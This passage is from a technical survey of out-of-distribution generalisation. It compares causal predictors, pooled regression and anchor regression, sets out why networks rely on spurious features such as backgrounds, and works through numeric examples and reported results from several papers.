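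This class limits the size of a non-causal input but doesn't restrict how that input relates to the target. The background of a photograph may predict the animal as it did in training, predict nothing, or predict the wrong animal, and the worst case is taken over all these possibilities, however improbable. The class does, however, exclude any change in the average of Y given its causes.

The result also holds for a narrower class of shifts. Christiansen and colleagues hold the noise distribution fixed and consider interventions on the inputs. They prove that the causal function has the lowest worst-case risk if the class contains at least one intervention that makes the inputs independent of the hidden source of the noise. Under that intervention, every predictor's risk is at least the noise variance, and the causal function's risk equals the noise variance under every intervention in the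 class.

For linear predictors, another sufficient condition is that the interventions can make the inputs vary without limit in every direction. Either condition can fail. If only σ² changes in the running example, and it can range from 1 to 100, the worst-case risk is 100 for the causal predictor and 1.27 for the pooled fit.

These guarantees also concern the true causal function, which we have to estimate. If an intervention moves the inputs outside their training range, the data do not determine the function there unless we assume something about its shape, such as linearity. Christiansen and colleagues show that such assumptions are necessary when the set of candidate functions is flexible. A neural network that uses only causal features may therefore still fail on inputs outside that range.

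### The case for keeping the feature

Given enough data and a flexible enough model, ERM finds the best predictor for the training distribution. If new cases come from that distribution, discarding an informative effect of the target only reduces accuracy, by a factor of 16 in the running example. A hospital that predicts disease among its own patients, with the same tests and procedures, would gain nothing from ignoring symptoms.

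Even a user who expects the distribution to shift may not want the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk. Suppose σ² = 15 and X₂ comes from a sensor that may fail, after which it always reads 0. The causal predictor has the lowest worst-case risk of any predictor, because a failed sensor carries no information about the noise. But the pooled fit has a lower average risk unless the probability of failure exceeds 52%. If a failed sensor reads 10 instead, the threshold drops to 12%. Average risk depends on both the probability of failure and the damage it does, but a worst-case criterion ignores the probability.

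If the sensor fails with probability one half, the best linear predictor is an intermediate one, with weights of about 0.68 on X₁ and 0.64 on X₂. ERM would find these weights if half of its training examples had a failed sensor. The predictor's risk is 3.9 when the sensor works and 16.5 when it fails and reads 0. Compared with the causal predictor, its risk is 11 lower when the sensor works and 1.5 higher when it fails.

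Gu and colleagues make a similar point with photographs of cows and camels. Suppose the background matches the animal in 95% of the photographs in one environment and 70% in another. A method that requires invariance ignores the background because the match rate varies. This is the right choice if the background never matches the animal in the new environment, but it may reduce accuracy wherever the match rate is above 50%.

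That threshold applies to a predictor that gives the background an appropriate weight; one fitted in a different environment needs a higher match rate. In the Colored MNIST example where the colour is right 85% of the time in training, the most accurate classifier always follows the colour. Its accuracy in a new environment equals the colour's match rate there, so it beats the digit alone only when that rate is above 75%. Judged by log loss, the fitted probabilities beat the digit alone above about 70%. Between 50% and 70%, the colour is still informative, but the trained model gives it too much weight.

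Christiansen and colleagues compare the causal function with a less conservative predictor, the one with the lowest worst-case risk over a chosen set of interventions. This predictor's worst-case risk is no higher than the causal function's if the interventions that actually occur all belong to that set, but it can be higher if others occur, even in linear problems. The gain in accuracy therefore depends on knowing roughly which shifts to expect.

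### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose a method for shifts of limited size. It uses an anchor, a variable that may affect the inputs, the target or hidden variables but that none of them affects. An anchor might record the hospital, the year or the experimental batch. Each residual, Y − bᵀX, splits into a part that a linear function of the anchor can predict and a remainder. Anchor regression chooses b to minimise

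E[(remainder)²] + γ E[(part predicted by the anchor)²].

If the anchor is an environment label, such as the hospital, the part of the residual it predicts is the average residual in each environment. The penalty then discourages predictions that are systematically too high in one hospital and too low in another.

The number γ sets the balance between the two terms. At γ = 1 they add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is pooled regression. At γ = 0 the method removes the anchor's influence from all the variables before fitting. As γ approaches infinity, it approaches instrumental variables regression, an econometric method that uses only the variation the anchor produces. That limit equals the causal predictor if the anchor affects the target only through the inputs and produces enough variation in them.

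Their example has one input, a hidden common cause H and an anchor A that is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

- X = A + H + ε_X
- Y = X + 2H + ε_Y

H and both disturbances have variance 1. The causal effect of X is 1, but X is endogenous because it contains H. Minimising the objective gives a weight of (γ + 4)/(γ + 2).

Now suppose a new environment replaces A with a fixed shift t. The risk of a predictor with weight b is

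(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + t²(1 − b)².

The causal weight of 1 removes the term in t, so the risk is 5 for every t. The other weights give a lower risk when t is small.

| Method | Weight on X | Risk at t = 0 | Risk at t = 1.8 | Risk at t = 5 | Causal weight is better beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor removed (γ = 0) | 2 | 3 | 6.24 | 28 | 1.41 |
| Pooled regression (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.3 | 2 |
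| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 | 3.46 |
| Causal weight (γ → ∞) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |

The training shifts have size 1. The causal weight beats pooled regression only for shifts larger than 2, and it beats anchor regression with γ = 5 only for shifts larger than 3.46.

In a linear structural causal model, the general theorem equates the anchor regression objective with the worst-case risk over shifts in the directions that the anchor produced in training, up to √γ times as large. The choice of γ therefore sets the size of shift that the regression is protected against. In the example, γ = 5 protects against shifts of up to 2.24. The theorem also covers shifts in the target and in hidden variables if the anchor acts on them. The causal predictor isn't protected against those shifts. In a simulation where the shift acts on the hidden common cause, Rothenhäusler and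 colleagues find that the causal weight does worse than pooled regression at every size of shift.

Anchor regression would not help in the original running example. Every variable has mean zero in both environments, so the average residual is zero whatever the weights, and the method returns the pooled fit for every γ. The two environments differ only in their variances, which do not affect the penalty.

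It does help if the environments differ in the average of the non-causal feature. Let σ² be 15 in both, and let X₂ = Y + η + A, so that one environment raises X₂ by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. The weight on X₂ is then

15/(16 + γ),

and the weight on X₁ is 1 minus this amount. Pooled regression gives X₂ a weight of 0.88. With γ = 100 the weight is 0.13, and the method has the lowest worst-case risk for shifts in X₂ of up to 10. At a shift of 10 its risk is 13.1, compared with 78.8 for pooled regression and 15 for the causal predictor. With no shift the three risks are 11.4, 0.99 and 15. Protection against shifts ten times as large as those in training therefore gives up most of the benefit of X₂, but the method still beats the causal predictor throughout this range.

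Gu and colleagues use a different penalty to move between the same two ends. Their method minimises

average risk over environments + γ Σ_j w_j |β_j|.

The weight w_j is an upper bound on how much predictions vary between environments when the model includes input j. Unlike the ordinary lasso, this penalty is heavier on inputs that make the fit vary. At γ = 0 the result is pooled regression. For large enough γ it is the causal predictor, provided the environments differ enough and the computation examines enough combinations of inputs. The weights compare fitted relations, so the method can respond to environments that differ only in variance.

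### A test in intensive care

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, applied the method to 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases in the United States, Europe and China. One task was to predict the level of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. They trained on several databases, with the database label as the anchor, and tested on a database left out of training. They also developed a nonlinear version based on boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees. The worst-case theorem does not cover that version.

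With a suitable γ, the boosted version lowered the mean squared error by around 1% on four of the test databases and by around 3% on a Chinese paediatric database, the most unusual of the nine. The linear version improved by 1% to 3% on three databases. For some databases, a model trained only on local patients would need about twice as many patients to match even these small percentage improvements.

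Choosing γ was difficult. The usual approach is to leave out one training database at a time and pick the γ whose model best predicts the one left out. This typically gave values between 1 and 4, which suit new databases that resemble the old ones but are too small for very different ones. Choosing γ by the worst result across databases doesn't solve the problem, because some databases are harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the shift. The theory assumes equal noise everywhere, which is not true of these data.

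The possible gain also has to be weighed against the value of local data. On the paediatric database, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients was as good as the one trained on all the outside data. Londschien and colleagues recommend using the outside model alone when local data are very scarce, refitting it when there are somewhat more, and ignoring it when they are plentiful. Collecting labels in the new environment, where possible, may therefore help more than any choice of γ.

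### Choosing features for each environment

The methods so far use a single predictor, chosen without data from the new environment. In the sensor example, someone who noticed that X₂ always reads 0 could switch to the causal predictor, and their risk would be 0.94 or 15 depending on the environment. No fixed linear predictor can achieve both. Zuo and Wang generalise this idea in environment-adaptive covariate selection, which uses unlabelled inputs from the new environment to choose which features to use.

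The paper's main setting is the proxy example described earlier, with Y = C₁ + C₂ + ε_Y and X = C₁ − C₂ + ε_X, where C₁ is hidden and a regression trained without any shifts gives the proxy X a weight of 1/2. If the average of C₁ stays the same, the proxy with this weight does harm exactly when the variance of X exceeds the variance of C₂ by more than 4. This happens when the variance of ε_X rises from 1 to more than 3, which is also the point where the regression slope of the noise on its estimate falls below 1/2.

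A shift in the hidden cause has the opposite effect. If the average of C₁ rises by 2, the risk of the predictor that uses only C₂ rises from 2 to 6, while the risk with the proxy rises only from 1.5 to 2.5, because the proxy rises with C₁ and so captures part of the change. Adding noise to C₂ does not change the comparison.

The variances of X and C₂ need no labels, so a program can check this condition before it makes any predictions. In the basic version of the method, training has three steps:

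1. Fit one predictor for each candidate set of features, using the pooled training data.
2. Measure the risk of every predictor in every training environment.
3. Learn a rule that takes a summary of an environment's inputs, such as their variances and correlations, and picks the predictor with the lowest expected risk.

In a new environment, the rule computes the same summary from unlabelled inputs and uses it to pick a predictor or take a weighted average of several. Nobody has to specify which features are causes, but the proxy must sometimes fail in the training environments, because otherwise the rule can't learn when to drop it.

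Unlabelled data are not always enough to determine whether to use the proxy. Suppose the variance of X rises by 8. If the extra variation comes from ε_X, the proxy has become unreliable, and using C₂ alone has a risk of 2, compared with 3.5 with the proxy. If it comes from C₁, the risk is 10 without the proxy and still 3.5 with it. C₂ and X have the same joint distribution in both cases, so distinguishing them requires labels. Without labels, the choice depends on knowing which change is more likely.

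In simulations of the proxy example without this ambiguity, the method usually had a lower error than either fixed choice. It could do worse than always keeping the proxy when training environments or examples were few and the target was noisy. Zuo and Wang also compared it with a contextual predictor, which lets every weight vary with the summary. With 20 training environments for each kind of shift, the contextual predictor had an error of 1.81, against 2.11 for the selection method. When they added eight irrelevant inputs, the contextual predictor's error rose to 3.02, and the selection method's was 2.15. The contextual predictor has more to learn from each environment, so it is more accurate than the selection method only when the training environments are informative enough.

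Two applications to real data gave smaller differences. In the first, Zuo and Wang predicted a transformed count of hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from temperature, felt temperature, humidity and wind speed. Each of 730 days was an environment. In the second, they predicted the logarithm of income from census records, with the 50 US states and Puerto Rico as the environments. The table gives the average squared error on environments held out from training. Invariant causal prediction was too slow to run on the 590 columns of the census data.

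| Method | Bicycle rentals | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled regression | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Lasso | 35.09 | 0.6168 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 | – |
| Environment-adaptive selection | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

On the bicycle data, adaptive selection had about 4% less error than pooled regression, and the contextual predictor had 13% less. The γ selected for anchor regression was 1 every time, so it was essentially pooled regression. Invariant causal prediction found no set of inputs with a stable relation to rentals, so it predicted the average. The results show that adapting to the day helps, but they are not clear evidence about when to discard a non-causal feature, because all four weather variables could plausibly affect whether people cycle.

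The differences on the income data are small compared with the variation between groups of held-out states. On this data, the adaptive methods learned their own summaries of each state. When Zuo and Wang replaced these with fixed summaries of each input's distribution, adaptive selection's error rose slightly to 0.6152, but the contextual predictor's rose to 1.18. Most of this increase came from Alaska, whose summary lay far outside the range of the training states. The contextual predictor's error there was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for adaptive selection and 0.78 for pooled regression.

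## When the causal features already determine the label

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2021) point out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that networks rely on features such as the background even when the object's shape determines the label perfectly. Information about the noise cannot explain why a network misclassifies a clear photograph of a cow on a beach, for example, because the cow's shape leaves almost no noise in the label.

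### Fully and partially informative causes

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, divide prediction problems by whether the other inputs add anything to the causal features. The causal features X_C are fully informative if, in every environment,

Y ⊥ X | X_C,

where ⊥ means "is independent of". The causal features are partially informative if this fails in at least one environment. (Strictly, the definition concerns features with a stable relation to the target, which are usually but not always its causes.)

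The causal features can be fully informative about the label even when the label is noisy. If annotators mislabel a random tenth of all images, regardless of what the images show, nobody can predict the labels with certainty. But nothing in an image helps predict whether its label is wrong, so the other features add no information beyond what the causal features provide.

In the full case, pooled linear regression is unbiased because every entry of m, the vector of covariances between the inputs and the noise, is zero, which makes the bias Σ⁻¹m zero. In the partial case, Ahuja and colleagues prove that ERM fails when a non-causal feature is correlated with the noise in some training environment. As the earlier examples of cancellation show, ERM fails only if these correlations also don't average out in the pooled data.

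The guarantee for the case where the causal features determine the label assumes that the causal relation is linear. Suppose X₁ has a standard normal distribution, Y = X₁², and X₂ = Y + η, where η is independent noise with variance 1. Y has no noise term, but it is also linearly uncorrelated with X₁, so a linear regression with an intercept gives X₁ a weight of 0 and X₂ a weight of 2/3. Arjovsky and colleagues use the same quadratic relation to show that a true cause can be useless to a model with too little capacity. Here the lack of capacity also makes the regression rely on X₂, an effect of the target.

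Classifiers can fail in both cases, even when the model family contains the right classifier. This matters because Ahuja and colleagues expect most data sets labelled by people to have fully informative causal features. They make an exception for blurred images, where annotators may use the background to guess the object. The background is then a cause of the annotation, though not of the object.

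### Two versions of Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST is a partial case. Arjovsky and colleagues flip a quarter of the labels, then colour each image according to its final label, red for 1 and green for 0. They randomly give the wrong colour to 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. A model that relies on colour will therefore be wrong on most test images. The table compares ERM with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for learning features that have the same best predictor in every environment.

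| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from the digit alone | 75% | 75% |

The colour helps in training because it helps predict which labels were flipped. In the pooled training data, the colour doesn't match the label in 15% of images. Colour and digit disagree when the label was flipped and the colour matches it, which happens in 0.25 × 0.85 = 21.25% of images, or when the label was not flipped and the colour is wrong, which happens in 0.75 × 0.15 = 11.25%. The probability that the label was flipped is therefore 21.25/32.5, or about 65%, when they disagree, and about 6% when they agree. Without the colour, it is 25% for every image.

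| Environment | Colour error | Flipped, if colour and digit disagree | Flipped, if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 20% | 57% | 8% |
| Second training environment | 10% | 75% | 4% |
| Pooled training data | 15% | 65% | 6% |
| Test environment | 90% | 4% | 75% |

In the pooled data, the expected label for an image of a 7 rises from 0.75 to 0.94 if the image is red and falls to 0.35 if it is green, so E[ε | X] is +0.19 for red images and −0.40 for green ones. In the test environment, red lowers the expected label and green raises it.

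The accuracies also show that the network used more than colour. No rule based on digit and colour can exceed 85% accuracy on the pooled training distribution, so the network's 87.4% suggests that it memorised some individual images. On the test data, a network that always followed the colour would score 10%. If it instead followed the digit in a share q of the cases where the two conflict, it would score 10% + 65% × q, so the observed 17.1% corresponds to following the digit in about 11% of those cases.

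*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a version in which the causal features fully determine the label. The label comes from the digit without flips, and a fair coin decides the colour. A selection step then keeps each image with a probability that depends on whether its colour matches its label. If it keeps 90% of the matching images and 10% of the others, the colour matches the label in 90% of the images that remain.

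The colour then predicts the label very well on its own but adds no information once we know the digit. Inclusion depends only on the colour and the digit, not on the noise as in the earlier selection example, so P(Y | X) is the same in every environment. This is covariate shift. If we flipped labels afterwards without looking at the colour, the probability of a flip would be the same whether or not the colour and digit agreed.

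ERM can still perform poorly on this version. Ahuja and colleagues tested both versions and tried adding an information bottleneck, which penalises the variance of the model's output so that the output retains less information about the input. The table gives test accuracy.

| Version | ERM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour follows the flipped label | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
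| Colour follows the digit | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |

IRM helps greatly when the colour carries information about the flips. It hardly helps when the colour carries no such information, which makes sense because a predictor that uses both digit and colour can be optimal in every environment when P(Y | X) never changes. The bottleneck helps in this second case, but in the first it only brings ERM to chance accuracy.

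### Many classifiers with no errors

A two-feature example shows how a classifier can rely on a feature that it does not need. In the version by Ahuja and colleagues, the causal feature is 0 or 1 and equals the label, and the other feature usually agrees with it. It is convenient to recode all three values as −1 and +1, so that the causal feature is x₁ = Y. A linear classifier with weights a and b predicts the sign of

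a·x₁ + b·x₂.

Suppose the causal and spurious features each take the values ±1, and the label equals the causal feature. A linear classifier with weight a on the causal feature and b on the spurious one makes no errors on the four possible combinations whenever a is greater than the absolute value of b. The weights (1, 0) use only the causal feature, but the weights (1, 0.9) also give an error rate of zero. Collecting more environments of this kind does not help tell these classifiers apart, because every classifier that satisfies the condition makes no errors in any of them.

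A classifier with no training errors can rely on x₂ and still be correct in a new environment, however much the proportions change, if the environment contains only combinations of features that also occur in training. For example, if it learned to classify every cow on sand correctly, it will also be correct on a test set made up entirely of cows on sand. But if x₂ takes the new value −2 when x₁ = 1, the classifier with weights (1, 0.9) has a score of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and gives the wrong label.

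Ahuja and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear classifiers, assuming unlimited data and using the error rate as the loss. ERM succeeds if every combination of causal and non-causal features possible in a new environment was also possible in training. It can fail if the non-causal features may take new values. This supports Arjovsky and colleagues' suggestion that ERM can find an invariant predictor when some available model makes no errors, provided the training data come from many environments.

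Even a classifier that uses only the causal features can fail on new values of them. If there is a gap between the classes in the training data, many boundaries fit inside it. A new case may fall in the gap, where the data don't determine its class. Ahuja and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error in this situation. Linear regression does not have this problem, because enough points on a line determine the rest of it.

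Many classifiers tie on the number of errors, but other losses can break the tie. If a tenth of the labels in the two-feature example were wrong at random, the classifier with the lowest expected log loss would give x₂ no weight, because the correct probability depends on x₁ alone. Without label noise, increasing the weights can always lower the log loss further, so no finite set of weights is best, and the training procedure determines how much the classifier relies on x₂.

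### Margins and the geometric skew

One common way to choose among perfect classifiers is to maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest training example. For a linear classifier, this means finding the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Gradient descent on the log loss moves towards the same solution if it runs long enough on separable data.

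In the two-feature example, the maximum-margin classifier ignores x₂. The four feature combinations give the constraints a + b ≥ 1 and a − b ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are (1, 0). This holds however rare the combinations with conflicting features are, as long as each occurs at least once. If they never occur, only the first constraint remains, and the smallest weights are (1/2, 1/2).

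Nagarajan and colleagues found this puzzling, because maximum-margin classifiers do rely on spurious features in more realistic data. They took random nonlinear features of MNIST digits and added a binary feature representing background colour. As they strengthened the colour's correlation with the label in training, accuracy fell on test images where the correlation was reversed.

To isolate the reason, they studied tasks that seem as easy as possible. The causal features determine the label and have the same distribution everywhere. The spurious feature takes two values in training, is independent of the causal features given the label, and enters the model as a separate input. A failure therefore cannot come from label noise or from difficulty separating the features.

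This happens because a larger data set usually needs larger weights to classify. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this in the digit data and suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult examples. They call the resulting difference between the majority and minority groups a geometric skew. If one image in 100 is hard to classify from its shape, a group of 1,000 cows on grass will contain about ten hard images, while a group of 20 cows on sand has an 82% chance of containing none.

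Suppose the hardest example in the majority group has a causal feature of size 0.1, while the hardest in the minority group has one of size 1. The spurious feature has size 1, pointing towards the correct label in the majority group and away from it in the minority group. With weight a on the causal feature and b on the spurious one, the conditions are

- majority: 0.1a + b ≥ 1
- minority: a − b ≥ 1.

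A classifier that uses only the causal feature needs a weight of 10 to fit the hard majority example. With both features, the smallest weights that meet both conditions are about 1.82 on the causal feature and 0.82 on the spurious one. The spurious feature helps fit the hard example, and the minority training examples are easy enough to classify correctly despite it. However, this classifier misclassifies new minority cases whenever the causal feature is smaller than 0.45.

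The first theorem in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* puts limits on this reliance for the easy tasks. Let r be the length of the smallest weight vector that classifies the minority from its causal features, divided by the length needed for the whole data set. If the spurious feature has size 1, its weight b satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ b ≤ 1/r − 1.

In the example r is 0.1, so the lower limit is 0.37 and the upper limit is 9. The lower limit is informative only when r is below 1/4. At r = 0.01 the skew is strong and the lower limit is 0.8, so the classifier must rely heavily on the spurious feature. At r = 0.9 there is little skew, and the upper limit of 0.11 keeps that reliance small.

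This mechanism depends on which examples are in the training sample, so the skew disappears if collecting more data eventually gives the minority group the same hard examples as the majority. More data does not remove the bias from a feature that carries information about the noise.

Margins also help to explain failures in neural networks, although the theorem does not cover such networks. In one experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues added a coloured line to the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard image data set. The line's colour depended on the class only in training, and a network's accuracy fell by roughly 10 percentage points or more when the relation changed. In another experiment, most training photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a minority had a green one, with no correlation between tint and animal. Accuracy still fell by roughly 20 points or more when all test images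 had the green tint. Nagarajan and colleagues trace this drop to a less visible correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels.

### Gradient descent and the statistical skew

Gradient descent may take a very long time to reach the maximum-margin classifier, even when that classifier ignores the spurious feature. Nagarajan and colleagues call the cause a statistical skew. In the two-feature example, x₂ agrees with the label in a share p of the training examples, while x₁ always agrees. All examples have the same loss at the start of training, so they contribute equally to the first weight update. The spurious weight therefore starts growing at p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 times the rate of the causal weight, which is 0.9 times when p = 0.95.

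The later steps are slow to undo this. Suppose the loss is exponential, e^(−score), where the score is positive for a correct prediction. It behaves much like log loss on separable data, and its equations have an exact solution. If both weights start at zero and training proceeds in very small steps for a time t, then

- a + b = ln(1 + 2pt)
- a − b = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

As t grows, the spurious weight b approaches ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.47 for p = 0.95. The causal weight a grows without limit, so the spurious feature's relative influence, b/a, tends to zero, but slowly, because a grows only as fast as the logarithm of t. For p = 0.95, b/a is 0.37 at t = 100, 0.24 at t = 1,000 and 0.11 at t = 1,000,000. If p is 1/2, b is zero for all t.

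This classifier makes no errors on the four training combinations at any of these times. At a ratio of 0.24, it misclassifies an example only when x₂ points the wrong way and is more than about four times its training size. The statistical skew is therefore most dangerous when a spurious feature can become much stronger than it was in training, or when hard examples also weaken the causal features' contribution.

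The information bottleneck speeds up the correction in this example. For p = 0.9 and one setting of the penalty, Ahuja and colleagues show that the ratio falls below 0.001 while the ratio under ordinary gradient descent is still at least 0.09.

Nagarajan and colleagues separated the effects of the two skews on neural networks. They made two copies of every image and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other, which gave them a control set with neither skew. They then duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new hard examples, so they leave the geometry unchanged. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on the duplicated set were still more sensitive to changes in the spurious feature than networks trained on the control set.

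For linear models on the easy tasks, their results imply that the model doesn't rely on the spurious feature when neither skew is present. They don't claim that the two skews explain every failure of a deep network, and their main conclusion is that no single mechanism is responsible.

### Regularisation and simple features

Researchers often attribute shortcut learning to a simplicity bias, meaning that training tends to favour patterns that are easy to represent. In an extreme example from Arjovsky and colleagues, predicting the target from its cause takes a weight of about a million, while predicting it from its effect takes a weight of about a millionth. A method biased towards small weights will tend to use the effect, however precisely the cause determines the target.

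*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses this preference in linear regression with many inputs. The target is a linear function of a group of core features plus noise that is independent of all inputs. A second group of spurious features is correlated with the core features but has no effect on the target, so the core features contain all the information the inputs carry about the target.

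To measure how much a model relies on spurious features, they replace an example's core features with those of an unrelated example and leave its spurious features alone. In their illustration, they put a truck in front of a boat's blue background. If the model's output still varies with the original label, "boat", the model must be using the background. They use the covariance between the output and the original label as the measure, which is zero for a model that ignores the spurious features.

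Without regularisation, and with enough data for a unique least-squares solution, the expected covariance is zero. Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, changes this. Suppose the target equals the core feature, so Y = X₁, and a spurious feature X₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with X₁. Both have variance 1. With a penalty multiplier λ, the weight on X₂ is

0.8λ / ((1 + λ)² − 0.64).

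At λ = 0 the weights on X₁ and X₂ are (1, 0). At λ = 0.6 they are (0.5, 0.25), which is the highest weight X₂ receives at any penalty. Splitting the weight between two correlated inputs loses some accuracy but reduces the sum of squared weights from 1 to about 0.31. With a very large penalty, both weights shrink towards zero.

Ridge regression had the opposite effect in the running example, where it lowered the weight on X₂ from 0.94 to 0.66. There X₂ carried information about the noise, so the unpenalised fit already relied on it, whereas in the full case the penalty creates that reliance.

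A feature that varies more needs a smaller weight to change the prediction by the same amount, so using it incurs a smaller penalty. If X₂ were three times as large, with the same correlation and λ = 0.6, its contribution in standard deviations would rise from 0.25 to 0.45, compared with 0.4 for X₁. Bombari and Mondelli treat this as a form of simplicity. They call a group of features simple if much of its variation lies in a single direction, as when all the pixels of a background become bluer together. When they altered image backgrounds to spread this variation more evenly, the model relied less on the backgrounds.

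Tuning the penalty for accuracy does not remove the reliance on spurious features. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, if the core features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and there are enough examples per input dimension, the penalty that minimises test loss on data from the training distribution lies in a range where reliance is positive and increases with the penalty. A penalty reduces the error caused by random noise in a finite sample, but it also suppresses signal, some of which the spurious features help to replace.

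Large models can behave as if they were trained with a penalty even without an explicit one. The paper studies a random features model, a two-layer network in which the first layer's weights are random and fixed and only the second layer is trained. When the number of second-layer weights grows sufficiently faster than the number of examples, the network's predictions approach those of ridge regression with a positive penalty. The size of this implicit penalty depends on the network's nonlinearity. In one simulation, it was about 0.05 for a standard nonlinearity and about 0.005 for one that was almost linear, and only the model with the standard nonlinearity clearly relied on spurious features without an explicit penalty. An ordinary two-layer network with both layers trained also relied on spurious features in image data when the explicit penalty was close to zero.

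Given these results, over-parameterisation (using more weights than examples) is a plausible source of shortcuts even when the non-causal features carry no information about the noise. The proof does not cover networks that learn their own features.

### How label noise can make a shortcut cheaper

Random label noise can make a classifier rely more on a spurious feature even if that feature is unrelated to which labels are wrong. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) shows how this happens when a linear classifier has enough inputs to memorise its training examples. Besides causal and spurious features, each example has thousands of irrelevant random inputs. The classifier can use these inputs to fit any example that the other features would misclassify, but this requires larger weights.

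Let γ be the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the true label, and let η be the share of labels that are then flipped at random. A classifier based on the causal features must memorise the flipped examples, a share η of the total. A classifier based on the spurious feature must memorise two kinds of example: those where the feature was right but the label was flipped, and those where the feature was wrong and the label was not. Their total share is

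γη + (1 − γ)(1 − η).

Subtracting η gives the extra memorisation that the shortcut requires:

n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η) examples out of n.

With n = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the spurious classifier has to memorise 10 more examples than the causal one if there is no label noise. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, it has to memorise 255 and the causal classifier 250. The difference falls to 5 because some of the flips make examples that contradicted the shortcut agree with it.

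The theorem weighs this extra cost against the saving from using a simpler feature. If C is the average cost of memorising one example, measured in squared weight, the spurious classifier has the smaller weights with high probability when

‖w_causal‖² − ‖w_spurious‖² ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C.

The left-hand side compares only the weights on the causal and spurious features. Gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights, so it favours the shortcut when this condition holds. Label noise makes the condition easier to meet by lowering the right-hand side, as does a stronger spurious correlation. More data make it harder to meet, because the number of exceptions to the shortcut grows with n.

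The comparison is between two pure strategies, but a real classifier can combine them. Qiao and Low found the same pattern in simulations where the classifier could use all the features. With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.99, the classifier was almost perfect on minority groups when the labels were clean, but its errors on them rose steadily as label noise increased. Errors on majority groups rose much less, and adding data reduced both kinds of error.

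They also varied the label noise in Colored MNIST. ERM was competitive with methods that compare environments when there was almost no noise, but fell behind as the noise approached 25%. They found no clear advantage for those methods on real data sets, and suggest that the conditions under which ERM fails may often not hold there.

The Colored MNIST result is hard to attribute to memorisation alone if the colours follow the flipped labels, as in the original construction, because raising the flip rate also makes the colour more informative about the noise. With a colour error of 15%, the most accurate classifier switches from the digit to the colour once more than 15% of the labels are flipped, even with unlimited data. Choosing the colours before flipping the labels would separate the two effects. The colour would then carry no information about the flips, so any increase in reliance on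 colour would have to come from the finite sample or the training procedure.

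## What separate environments reveal that pooling hides

Pooled regression gives the same fit for the running example's two environments as for a single environment with σ² = 15. Fitting each environment separately keeps the differences that pooling averages away. The table shows the least-squares weights and mean squared error for each choice of inputs.

| Inputs | Weights at σ² = 10 | Weights at σ² = 20 | Remaining error |
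|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20, then 40 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10, then 20 |
| X₂ | 20/21 | 40/41 | 0.952, then 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/21 and 20/21 | 0.909, then 0.952 |

The regression on X₁ alone gives a weight of 1 in both environments, while every fit that includes X₂ changes slightly. With both inputs, the weight on X₂ rises by only 0.043, so distinguishing the change from chance takes several hundred examples from each environment. The photographs of cows could show a similar pattern. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one country where 80% of the cows stand on green pasture and another where 90% do, so pasture predicts "cow" in both, but not equally well.

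These comparisons depend on how we divide the data. If we shuffle the pooled data and cut them into two random halves, both halves have the same distribution and the fits differ only by chance. Dividing by the target is worse because it destroys the stable relation we want to find. If one half contains the cases with Y above zero and the other contains the rest, cases with X₁ = 0 have a positive average Y in one half and a negative one in the other.

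No amount of data from a single environment is enough to determine which features are causal. Fan and colleagues prove this by showing that any linear predictor using a non-causal feature is exactly E[Y | X] for some distribution with the same causal relation. The data from σ² = 10 alone give weights of 1/11 and 10/11. These might be the effects of two causes, or X₁ might be the only cause. The weights change in a second environment with σ² = 20, which rules out the first explanation. They would have stayed the same if both inputs were causes and Y depended on its causes in the same way everywhere.

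### Testing the residuals

Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, turns this comparison into a statistical test. For each set of inputs, it tests whether a single regression fits every environment and leaves residuals with the same distribution in each. It reports the inputs common to every set that passes. If its assumptions hold, all the reported inputs are causes with a probability the user chooses, such as 95%.

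The running example breaks one of those assumptions because the noise variance changes between environments. The residual of the regression on X₁ is ε, whose variance doubles from 10 to 20, so Arjovsky and colleagues call the method unsuited to their example. With unlimited data, every set of predictors fails the test, including the empty set, and the method reports no causes.

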